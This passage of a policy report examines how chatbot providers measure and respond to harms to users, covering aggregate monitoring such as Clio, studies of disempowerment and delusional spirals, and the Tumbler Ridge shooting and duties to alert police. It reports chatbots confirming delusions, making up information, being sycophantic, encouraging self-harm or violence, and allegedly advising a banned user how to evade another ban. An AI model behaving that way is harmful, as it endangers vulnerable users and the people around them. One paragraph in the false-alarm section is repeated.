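Researchers need far fewer conversations if they test the kind where they expect harm. Suppose the chatbot harms only users in crisis, who have one in every 1,000 conversations, and does so in one of every 100 of those. The overall rate is still one in 100,000, but a tester who poses as a user in crisis needs only about 300 conversations for the same 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. To estimate how many people are harmed, however, the tester must know how many real users are in crisis, and only the provider can count them.

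### How aggregate monitoring works

*Aggregate monitoring* reports patterns over many conversations without showing individual ones to a human reader. Anthropic described an influential version in 2024, which it called Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how the system turns raw chats into a list of topics:

1. *Summarize.* A language model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out anything that could identify someone.
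2. *Cluster.* Software converts each summary into a long list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then sorts nearby summaries into groups.
3. *Suppress small groups.* The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from the system's output, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a group that is too small.
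4. *Describe.* A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. *Audit.* A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

Analysts see only the descriptions and the counts. To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio put 94 percent of them in the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort chats by topic, but the test did not cover the harder task of judging whether an answer harmed somebody.

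The method can reveal patterns that nobody would notice in a single chat. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. It is also cheap, at an estimated $48.81 per 100,000 conversations in 2024.

But the steps that protect privacy also hide some victims. If fifty users each read the false accusation against Maria Lindqvist, the invented dentist, the first step would remove her name, and the fifty chats would probably join a much larger group of chats from people looking for a dentist. If the software grouped them separately, the audit should delete that group, because any useful description would identify her. The provider would have to search for her name, which it has no reason to do until she complains.

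Small samples hide rare harms in the same way. A harm that occurs in one in 100,000 conversations would appear about 15 times in a sample of 1.5 million, too few to meet a minimum of 50. To reach that minimum, the provider would need a sample of about 5 million conversations, which would cost roughly $2,400 at the 2024 price.

### Measuring disempowerment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to study 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude over one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could *disempower* a user, meaning lead the user to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that are not really their own, or act against their own values.

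A small model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem was distortion of reality, such as Claude confirming a delusion or making up information. It appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations, although Sharma and colleagues expect the rate to differ between chatbots.

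These ratings describe the potential for harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief, such as ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator because of it. The true rate could be higher, since people who act on bad advice don't always tell the chatbot afterward.

About 8 percent of chats about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of chats about software. A provider that looked only at its overall average could easily miss this difference.

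The accuracy check was lenient. The larger model's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale has only four levels. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the correct rating for all but the severe conversations, which matter most. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their rates as precise. They also rated each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person whose delusion grew over several months.

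Among conversations in the study that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. A provider that waits for complaints will miss many of these conversations, and one that trains its model on ratings may produce more of them. In the same data, these conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, because the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

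### Letting outsiders choose the questions

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups use the system, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. According to *Enabling independent research*, Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public independent studies on an AI company's usage data. Teams at Stanford and Oxford each wrote questions to run on about 250,000 Claude conversations. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did the same with about 250,000 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

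The researchers never saw any conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the company ran the analysis and its staff read every group description before sharing it. Staff edited or removed 1.8 to 3.3 percent of each team's descriptions, and dropped one of Oxford's questions because they suspected that a badly worded prompt had produced misleading results. The contracts let Anthropic object on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidentiality or accuracy, but not because a finding was embarrassing.

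This arrangement gives outsiders much more independence than they usually get, but Anthropic controlled the data and chose the partners, all of whom it already knew. The sample of 250,000 conversations is also too small to detect rare harms. If a harm occurred once in every 100,000 conversations, the sample would contain two or three cases, and the system would suppress them.

Anthropic also warned its partners that the output can exaggerate harm. If researchers ask the model to criticize Claude's behaviour in each conversation, it will find something to criticize in all of them, however trivial. The prompts also slightly favour descriptions that make harmful behaviour clear. Researchers can reduce this exaggeration by letting the model answer that nothing was wrong.

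### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

The best-known figures on distressed users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In October 2025, the company estimated that in a given week:

- 0.15 percent of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent
- 0.07 percent showed possible signs of a mental health emergency involving psychosis or mania
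- 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like, checked them with outside clinicians, and used a system that flags matching conversations. It called the results an initial analysis that could change significantly as its methods improved. It also acknowledged that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases.

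False alarms matter a great deal when the condition is rare. Suppose 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A system that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. The company would then report a rate more than twice the true one. These error rates are invented because OpenAI's announcement does not give the real ones.

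OpenAI does not appear to have published newer estimates of this kind, although by September 2026 it claimed more than a billion weekly users. Its first report on teenagers, in October 2026, emphasized how long they use ChatGPT. They average less than 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2 percent use it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). A low average is compatible with very heavy use by a few people. If 10 million teenagers used ChatGPT, 2 percent would be 200,000.

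### What such figures cannot show

None of these estimates shows that ChatGPT made anybody suicidal or psychotic. In US government surveys, about 5 percent of adults say they have seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal. Some may have turned to ChatGPT because they were already ill, and some may have felt better afterwards. The percentage could be the same whether a chatbot prevents deaths or causes them.

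Readers also cannot tell from the figures how many distressed users got a bad answer. OpenAI reported that an update had cut the rate of inadequate responses about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65 percent, but the announcement does not give the rate before or after. If 1 percent of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning still got such a response, that would be 12,000 people a week, while a rate of 0.01 percent would mean 120.

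To learn whether the chatbot caused harm, someone would have to compare what happened to similar people who used different versions of it or did not use it. The provider has the conversations, hospitals and coroners have the medical records, and none of them has both.

### Donated transcripts

People who believe a chatbot harmed them can give researchers their whole chat history. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 such people for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Some volunteered through a survey. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by AI, and journalists referred a few whose stories they had investigated.

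The researchers wrote 28 labels for things a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be conscious. A Google model then applied the labels to every message. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages had markers of sycophancy. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages, though this does not show that the romance kept people talking.

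The paper's results on self-harm are more mixed than the OECD's summary, which said that chatbots "often" encouraged it. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, which they did in 69 messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested help 56.4 percent of the time and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9 percent of the time. It responded worse to thoughts of violence, encouraging them in a third of 82 cases according to most of the paper, although one passage gives 17 percent.

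The sample contains only cases that someone reported as harmful, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions, so it cannot show how common such experiences are. When they could identify the model in a chat, it was usually GPT-4o, which is no longer in the ChatGPT app.

Donated transcripts have the advantage of covering months of one person's life. The 19 histories contain 4,761 conversations, and a reader can follow how a belief develops from one conversation to the next. Sharma and colleagues could not do this with their 1.5 million conversations.

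The study also gives reason to be cautious about automated labels. Two researchers read every message that the model had labelled as suicidal or violent. They agreed with 69 of the 81 labels for suicidal messages, but only 82 of the 133 for violent ones. Companies use similar software to make their estimates, and outsiders usually cannot check the messages on which those estimates are based.

### Test accounts and simulated users

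Researchers can simulate vulnerable users instead of waiting for volunteers. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and had them hold more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of AI models. Other AI models then graded the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

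The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2 to 36 percent of the simulated conversations, compared with 69 to 82 percent for GPT-4o and two other older models. Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, but many would still help with a farewell note or a story about suicide when the user's distress should have been obvious. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios' *Study* (2026) that "models aren't great at detecting that."

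Transluce tested every model with the same simulated users, so it could compare models fairly, which is impossible with real conversations. But the percentages do not apply to real users, because Transluce deliberately made many of the simulated ones difficult. "Almost never" is also imprecise. If Transluce divided the conversations evenly, each version had about 650, and a model that never facilitated suicide in that many could still do so in as many as one in 200 conversations with such users.

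Transluce also had limited access to some models. It could test GPT-4o and similar older models only through the developer interface, because the companies had removed them from their consumer apps, where the models may have had different instructions and safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave Transluce special access to study such differences, and the first two also supplied anonymized information about how real users discuss mental health. This made the tests more realistic, but the best outside audit still depended on the cooperation of the companies being audited. Transluce published the template for its agreements with them so that readers could judge its independence.

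Testing through an account in the ordinary app comes closer to what a user gets. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, and gets some of its money from companies whose products it tests. Its staff ran more than 4,000 prompts on teenage accounts before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers in August.

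After the launch, ChatGPT failed to suggest crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where the institute thought it should have. The testers also discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts that already had weeks of such conversations.

OpenAI objected that alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have finished too early, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese report of a Reuters story. Common Sense Media replied that it had left some accounts linked for long enough and that none of the test accounts produced a timely alert.

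Both could be right about different accounts, and only OpenAI's records could show how many tests its delay affected. But a parent whose child is in danger on the first evening would hardly care whether the alert failed or had not started yet. The dispute also shows a general weakness of test accounts, because a safety system that learns from an account's history may treat a new account with only alarming messages differently from a real teenager's account.

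### Public chats and incident databases

Some large collections of real conversations are public. One of them, WildChat, contains chats from people who let researchers publish what they typed in exchange for free access to ChatGPT models. Anyone can search it without asking a provider, and Anthropic uses it to try out questions before applying them to its own users' data. But people who know that strangers may read their chats are less likely to confess to suicidal thoughts. Tamkin and colleagues also found that WildChat has many requests for image-generation prompts, and that a similar dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M, has more users testing the model's limits than Claude does.

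Even with the full text available, researchers have to decide what to count. epocrates, a medical reference service, summarizes an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations that used several definitions of a mental health conversation. Under a strict definition, which required an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem, 0.21 percent of the conversations qualified. The share depended almost entirely on the definition, so a provider can make the same traffic look reassuring or alarming by choosing which definition to use.

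Incident databases record harms after they happen. The AI Incident Database, which is public, accepts submissions from anyone and relies mainly on news reports. It can show that the same kind of failure has happened at several companies, each of which might otherwise treat its own case as isolated. But it includes only cases that somebody noticed, blamed on AI and made public. Because it has no count of harmless conversations, it can't show whether a rise in entries reflects more harm, more users or more press coverage.

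### Why would a provider look, and why would it publish?

Providers have commercial reasons to study their traffic. They want to know what customers do with the product, and abuse such as spam costs them money. Finding a dangerous fault early may also prevent deaths and lawsuits. But an internal study that finds harm can become evidence that the provider knew about it, and fixing the fault may annoy users who liked the faulty answers.

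Providers have weaker reasons to publish. Tamkin and colleagues say that competition discourages them from releasing usage data, even when it would serve the public, because rivals could learn about their customers from it. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* attributes much of the public's ignorance to "intentional opacity" by the big companies. Privacy is a real reason to withhold transcripts, but a poor reason to withhold an error rate or a count of failures.

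The companies' publications so far fit both explanations. OpenAI released its estimates of suicidal users two months after Adam Raine's parents sued, in an announcement about how much ChatGPT had improved. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the unflattering result about thumbs-up ratings. But neither company had to publish, and readers cannot tell what other studies they ran without publishing the results.

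### The comparison with drug safety

Moore and colleagues want AI companies to share anonymized data on harmful events with researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. Medicine has had a similar system for decades. In the United States, a drug company must report a serious and unexpected side effect to the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days of learning of it, and doctors and patients can also submit reports.

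Statisticians can find warning signs in these reports without knowing how many people took the drug. If 2 percent of the reports about one drug mention liver failure, compared with 0.2 percent of the reports about all other drugs, the difference is worth investigating. The same calculation could work for chatbots. If delusions made up a much larger share of the reports about one model than of the reports about others, that would be worth knowing, though publicity about the model could also explain it.

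The comparison fails in several ways. A doctor usually knows which drugs a patient takes and has learned to suspect them when symptoms appear, but few doctors ask about chatbots. Every pill in a packet contains the same substance, whereas a chatbot's answers vary, so a useful report would need to include the model version and at least part of the conversation. Drug reports also concern the person who took the drug, so a similar system would miss someone like Lindqvist, who never used the chatbot.

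Side-effect reports work best when the injury is rare and distinctive. Doctors in the early 1960s connected thalidomide with birth defects because the limb defects they saw were so rare. Heart attacks are so common that reports alone could not settle whether the painkiller Vioxx was causing them. Its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial comparing it with a placebo. Suicide and psychosis are more like heart attacks because they were common long before chatbots.

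Antidepressants are the closest parallel, because the people who take them are already at higher risk of suicide. For years, nobody could tell from individual cases whether the drug or the illness was to blame. In 2004, the Food and Drug Administration pooled 24 trials with more than 4,400 children and teenagers. About 4 percent of those on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, against 2 percent on a placebo, and nobody in the trials died by suicide. The difference was convincing because patients were randomly assigned to the drug or the placebo.

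Chatbots do not have to go through such trials before release, but a provider could run one more easily than a drug company can. Software companies routinely assign users at random to one of two versions of a product and compare the results. A provider could do this with two versions it believed to be equally safe, then count how many people in each group began to express delusions or suicidal thoughts, although the count would miss anything users did not type.

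## When should a provider alert the police?

Aggregate figures can show a provider that its chatbot responds badly to violent users, but somebody has to read an individual user's conversation to decide whether to call the police about them. In June 2025, OpenAI decided not to call the police about a user who, eight months later, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

### What OpenAI knew and did

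OpenAI has confirmed the main events of 2025. Its automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account, which contained scenarios involving gun violence, and a group of employees debated whether to notify the police. Company leaders decided the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, according to Mother Jones (2026). The company banned the account but did not notify the police.

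Van Rootselaar opened a second account. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, said the company had a system for catching banned users who came back but discovered this account only after her name became public. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, and finally herself. Police said she also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The article also reported OpenAI's disclosure of the ban ten days after the attack.

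O'Leary's letter, dated February 26, also announced a policy change. In 2025 OpenAI had looked for "credible and imminent planning". Under the new criteria, it may refer a user who has not discussed the target, means or timing of an attack if there could still be a risk of imminent violence. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the banned account to the police if the company discovered it today. She added that the company had begun revising its criteria several months earlier. If looser criteria were already in force before the shooting, reviewing recent bans again might have brought the case back to the company's attention, but O'Leary did not mention such a review.

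OpenAI's public wording also became firmer. In August 2025, *Helping people when they need it most* said the company "may" notify the police of imminent threats to others. By April 2026, *Our commitment to community safety* said it does notify them of an "imminent and credible risk". That month, Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities (Fortune, 2026).

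### What the plaintiffs allege

Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April and 30 more in September, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blames OpenAI for the September lawsuits because it left mediation. The province then filed its own suit.

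The plaintiffs' account of June 2025 goes further than OpenAI's. They allege that the automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that a safety team recommended telling the police, and that leaders vetoed the recommendation to protect the company's reputation. They also claim the decision belonged to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). No court has tested either version.

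Less is certain about the second account. In September, Mark Follman of *Mother Jones* reported that Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT about the ban and that it advised her how to avoid another one. He also reported that ChatGPT refused some of her violent requests and answered others, and that on the day of the attack she asked it about school shootings. Follman says he read "significant portions" of her chats, but The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that he does not disclose his sources in the article. A judge has ordered the court to release most of the chats on December 8, which should let the public check his reporting.

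The chats alone may not show whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that Follman asked the company and got no answer. OpenAI had a technical problem if its systems missed the account, but if they flagged it and nobody acted, the company repeated its June 2025 decision with more evidence. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting and that the company is challenging the order in court.

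In September, OpenAI gave the California court one of its two main reasons to dismiss the victims' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's policing, mental health treatment, firearms rules and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replies that OpenAI decided in the United States not to call the police. The choice of court could affect how much compensation the victims receive, since Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering.

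In November, OpenAI also argued that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). This argument might defeat a claim over what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar. It seems much weaker against the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, because that claim concerns what employees did after reading her messages.

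### A provider may call, but need not

The Stored Communications Act has an *emergency exception* to its ban on disclosure. The exception allows but does not require a provider to give the contents of communications to a government agency if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure "without delay".

US federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse when they learn of it on their services. Providers that fail to report can be fined, but the law does not require them to search for the material. No comparable federal statute covers a user who seems likely to kill someone.

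The emergency exception is also hard to apply to the Tumbler Ridge case. A possible attack several months away may not require disclosure "without delay", and OpenAI's insistence on imminence may partly reflect that wording. The Act also defines a government agency as an American one, so the exception as written does not cover a direct report to Canadian police, though a provider can report through the FBI instead. The Act would not limit these disclosures if courts decide that it does not apply to chatbots at all, which one judge's recent ruling against OpenAI leaves possible.

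Canada's federal privacy law similarly allows, but does not require, a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security.

### Is a provider like a therapist?

American law generally does not require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person's violence. Courts make exceptions for some special relationships, and the families' best precedent concerns a therapist.

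In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly, thought he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they know that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, or should know it by the standards of their profession.

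California has since narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a juvenile offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood and did so soon after his release. The same court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood, because he had not threatened an identifiable person. A later statute limits therapists' liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Whether the Tumbler Ridge victims could meet that test depends on whether Van Rootselaar's first account pointed to a particular person, or at least to her school.

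The comparison with a therapist fails for most of what a provider does. A therapist has met the patient, knows their history and can ask whether they own a gun, while a classifier scores hundreds of millions of users the provider has never met, some of whom are writing violent fiction. A therapist also sees only a few dozen patients at a time, so even an overcautious one will make few mistaken reports.

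A chatbot company is more comparable to a therapist once an employee is reviewing the user's account. By then the company has the user's name or at least an email address, a trained reviewer, and a written record that may be more complete than a therapist's notes. The reviewer still cannot interview the user, but the chatbot can ask questions, and the company can look at months of earlier conversations. Van Rootselaar's case had reached this stage, so OpenAI cannot answer the plaintiffs just by pointing out how many people use ChatGPT.

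*Tarasoff* also shows that a report to the police may not prevent a death, since someone did alert the police in that case and Tarasoff still died. British Columbia claims in its complaint that "[o]ne telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The plaintiffs will have to show what the police would probably have done in the summer of 2025 with chats about gun violence that gave no date for an attack.

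### One million false alarms

Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, 100 of whom will carry out a mass attack in the coming year. Suppose also that a classifier, more accurate than any real system is likely to be, flags 99 percent of the future attackers and 0.1 percent of everyone else.

Suppose a provider has one billion users, 100 of whom are future attackers, and its detection system flags 99 of the attackers and 0.1 percent of everyone else. The system would flag about one million harmless people. If the provider sent every flag to the police, they would investigate about 10,000 harmless people for each attacker and would probably soon stop reading the reports.

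The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on what the provider is looking for. If the classifier looked for anyone who would seriously injure another person, there might be 10,000 such users instead of 100. With the same error rates, about one flag in 100 would be correct, up from one in 10,000, but that is still a poor basis for sending officers to someone's door.

Human review can remove most of the false alarms. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the million flags, the work would take about 167,000 hours a year, which would require roughly 90 full-time employees. A company of OpenAI's size could easily afford that, although Pulitzer Center found a tiny team that could not keep up. Accuracy is a harder problem than cost. If the reviewers cleared 99 percent of the harmless users and reported 90 percent of the attackers, they would still report about 10,000 harmless people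 to the police.

The provider can reduce the number further by reporting only users who name a target and describe steps towards an attack. Suppose this rule catches 40 of the 100 attackers but wrongly flags only one in ten million other users.

| Procedure | Attackers reported | Other people reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 99 | about 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
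| Classifier, then human review | 89 | about 10,000 | 1 in 113 |
| Narrow trigger | 40 | 100 | 2 in 7 |

These rates are invented, but any real threshold involves the same trade-off. The narrow trigger produces reports the police can act on but misses 60 attackers. OpenAI says its 2025 threshold missed Van Rootselaar for this reason.

Requiring danger to be imminent is a particularly harmful way to limit when providers report. If a user reveals plans eight months ahead, the danger is not yet imminent, but an early report would leave time for an interview, treatment or the removal of guns. OpenAI has kept the word "imminent" in its policy, yet it promises that it would now refer the June 2025 account. It must be reading the word loosely or finding signs of danger in that account that it did not recognize then.

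That promise is easy to make now that everyone knows what Van Rootselaar did, because knowing it changes how her old messages read. A fairer test would be to take the accounts OpenAI banned for violent content in June 2025, remove the names, and ask reviewers which ones they would report under the new criteria. If they picked hers and four others, OpenAI made a bad mistake, but if they picked 4,000 others, the new criteria may be unworkable. Only OpenAI could supply the accounts.

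### How often do providers call the police?

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Its service has more than a billion weekly users, so that is about one referral for every five million. At that pace, OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year, far closer to the narrow trigger in the table than to the other two procedures.

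OpenAI has not published how many accounts its systems flagged, which countries the reports went to, how many reports led to an arrest, or how the total compares with earlier quarters, so outsiders cannot tell whether 200 reports is too many or too few. The company has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including any of these figures.

OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and links to two news reports as evidence. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI about the farmer, and the FBI told Brazil's justice ministry. The police held the man for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

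These dates put the arrest in June, so this referral cannot be one of the 200. The man also denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the police could not see whether he had been writing a story at the chatbot's suggestion, or whether the chatbot had encouraged him. A provider that reports a user has an interest in leaving out its chatbot's replies, so any rule on referrals should require the full conversation.

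Anthropic appears to make referrals too, though the evidence is weaker. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), a post on a personal blog, describes two voluntary reports to the police within six weeks. One involved a user in San Francisco who had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa found no published threshold for either report. Anthropic may have made others that never became public.

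### Blocking the account instead

Providers can act on far weaker evidence when they take a milder step than calling the police, such as ending a conversation, suspending an account or alerting the parents of a teenager with linked parental controls. OpenAI's 2025 policy was not to refer users at risk of self-harm to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

A court can order one of these milder measures. The woman who sued OpenAI in April 2026 over her ex-boyfriend's use of ChatGPT told the court that she was in immediate danger. He had been arrested in January on four felony counts, including communicating bomb threats, and a court found him unfit to stand trial. According to her complaint, he then left a mental health facility because of a procedural failure by the state. On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing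 on May 6 and to give his chat logs to her lawyers within four days, Bloomberg Government reported.

The logs may have been the more valuable part of the order, because the woman could use them to learn what the man had been planning and take precautions. Giving her that information is close to what *Tarasoff* requires of a therapist. She got the logs because she already knew who was threatening her and suspected that he was using ChatGPT, whereas the students in Tumbler Ridge knew neither of those things.

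Human review can also fail, if her complaint is accurate. She alleges that OpenAI's system flagged the man's account in August 2025 under the label "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it. The next day, an employee allegedly reviewed the account, which contained the names of people he was targeting, and restored it, treating the deactivation as a mistake. She says OpenAI then ignored her report of abuse. OpenAI says it suspended the account on April 8, when it first heard about the situation.

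Suspension does little harm to an innocent user, and the provider can reverse it. But Van Rootselaar's second account shows how easily a banned user can return, and a determined one can switch to another company's chatbot. After a ban, the provider also can no longer see what the user is planning. If reviewers are worried enough about violence to ban someone, they should at least decide explicitly whether to tell the police or a threatened person, and record the decision.

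### Should the law require a report?

The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases want courts to recognize a duty to report. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, argues that ChatGPT differs from a search engine because "the chatbot is helping plan murders". If he is right, OpenAI is in a worse position than a bystander, because it helped create the danger and then learned about it. Eby also considers it unacceptable for companies to decide on their own whether to report.

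In *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, Giansante makes the general case for legislation. The article appeared on the website of CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, but gives her own view. She argues that Parliament has never specified what AI companies must do when their systems detect dangerous behaviour, so each company sets its own threshold and faces no penalty for getting it wrong. She is sceptical of a proposal from two local chambers of commerce to ban AI tools for under-16s. Such a ban would not have covered Van Rootselaar, who was at least 17 when OpenAI closed her first account.

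Giansante cites banks, which must report transactions they suspect of financing terrorism or laundering money, and health professionals as models for a reporting duty. The banking example supports her less than she suggests. American banks, casinos, money transfer companies and other financial businesses together file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, partly because they risk a penalty for missing a criminal and almost none for reporting an innocent customer. A chatbot provider with the same incentives would move from the bottom row of the table towards the top. But the banks' reports go first to a specialist agency that filters them for the police, and chatbot referrals could work the same way. Giansante notes that Altman and Canada's AI minister reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations.

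A duty to report could also discourage dangerous people from revealing their plans. In 2014, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated that mandatory duties to warn had raised homicide rates by about 5 percent, perhaps because some patients stopped confiding in therapists or some therapists avoided violent patients. This is a single study of a hard question, and users may treat chatbots quite differently from therapists, but it suggests that a duty to report would not necessarily save lives.

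Canada's Bill C-34 does not require providers to alert the police. It relies on a regulator's guidelines and on providers disclosing any criteria they have for doing so. A bereaved family could fairly complain that a provider with no criteria would have nothing to disclose. The civil liberties objection is that the bill could lead to too many reports. Companies that fear lawsuits will probably treat the guidelines as a minimum and report more people than the guidelines suggest, and no judge would review a referral before the police received a private conversation. The person reported might be a novelist, or a frightened teenager who has violent thoughts but no plan.

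Providers accept that they should sometimes call the police but want to make that decision themselves. O'Leary's letter stresses the privacy of the "vast majority" of users, and OpenAI argues that police, families and mental health professionals have context that a chatbot company lacks. That is a good reason to involve those people earlier, but it does not explain why the company alone should set the threshold, particularly when it also has a reputation to protect.

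In the United States, a duty to scan every conversation for threats could lead courts to exclude the evidence found. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, does not apply to a company that searches its own records for its own reasons. If the government compels the search, a court may treat the company as a government agent and apply the amendment. A legislature can reduce this risk by requiring providers to report only what they discover, as the law on child abuse material does.

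The most defensible duty would therefore begin when a trained employee has read a conversation and concluded that the user poses a serious danger to an identifiable person or place, even if an attack is not imminent. The law could protect providers from liability for honest mistakes, whether they reported a user or decided not to, so that they had no reason to report everyone. This rule would probably have required a report on the stalking suspect's account if the woman's allegations are true. It might also have required one on Van Rootselaar's, depending on what OpenAI's reviewers concluded in June 2025.

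The weakness of this rule is that a provider could escape it by reading fewer conversations. A company that hired 90 reviewers would take on more legal risk than a company with none, which would never discover anything. A regulator would need to see how many conversations each provider's systems flagged, how many of those an employee read, and how many the provider reported to the police. Otherwise, the regulator could not tell whether a company made few reports because its users were peaceful or because it had stopped looking.

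## What does monitoring cost in privacy, and what can reduce the cost?

OpenAI's employees could review Jesse Van Rootselaar's messages because the company had stored them, and it also stores other people's conversations. Theodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that the same stored conversation can be referred to police, demanded by a government, used as evidence in a lawsuit and exposed in a data breach. The memory, logging and personalization that make a chatbot useful also create the record that exposes its user to all four risks.

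Christakis is right that all four depend on storage, so deleting a conversation reduces all of them. But they differ in how much they expose. Lawyers can negotiate a demand for 120 million conversations down to 20 million, and a judge can limit the police to one account, while a thief takes whatever is stored.

### Ordinary warrants

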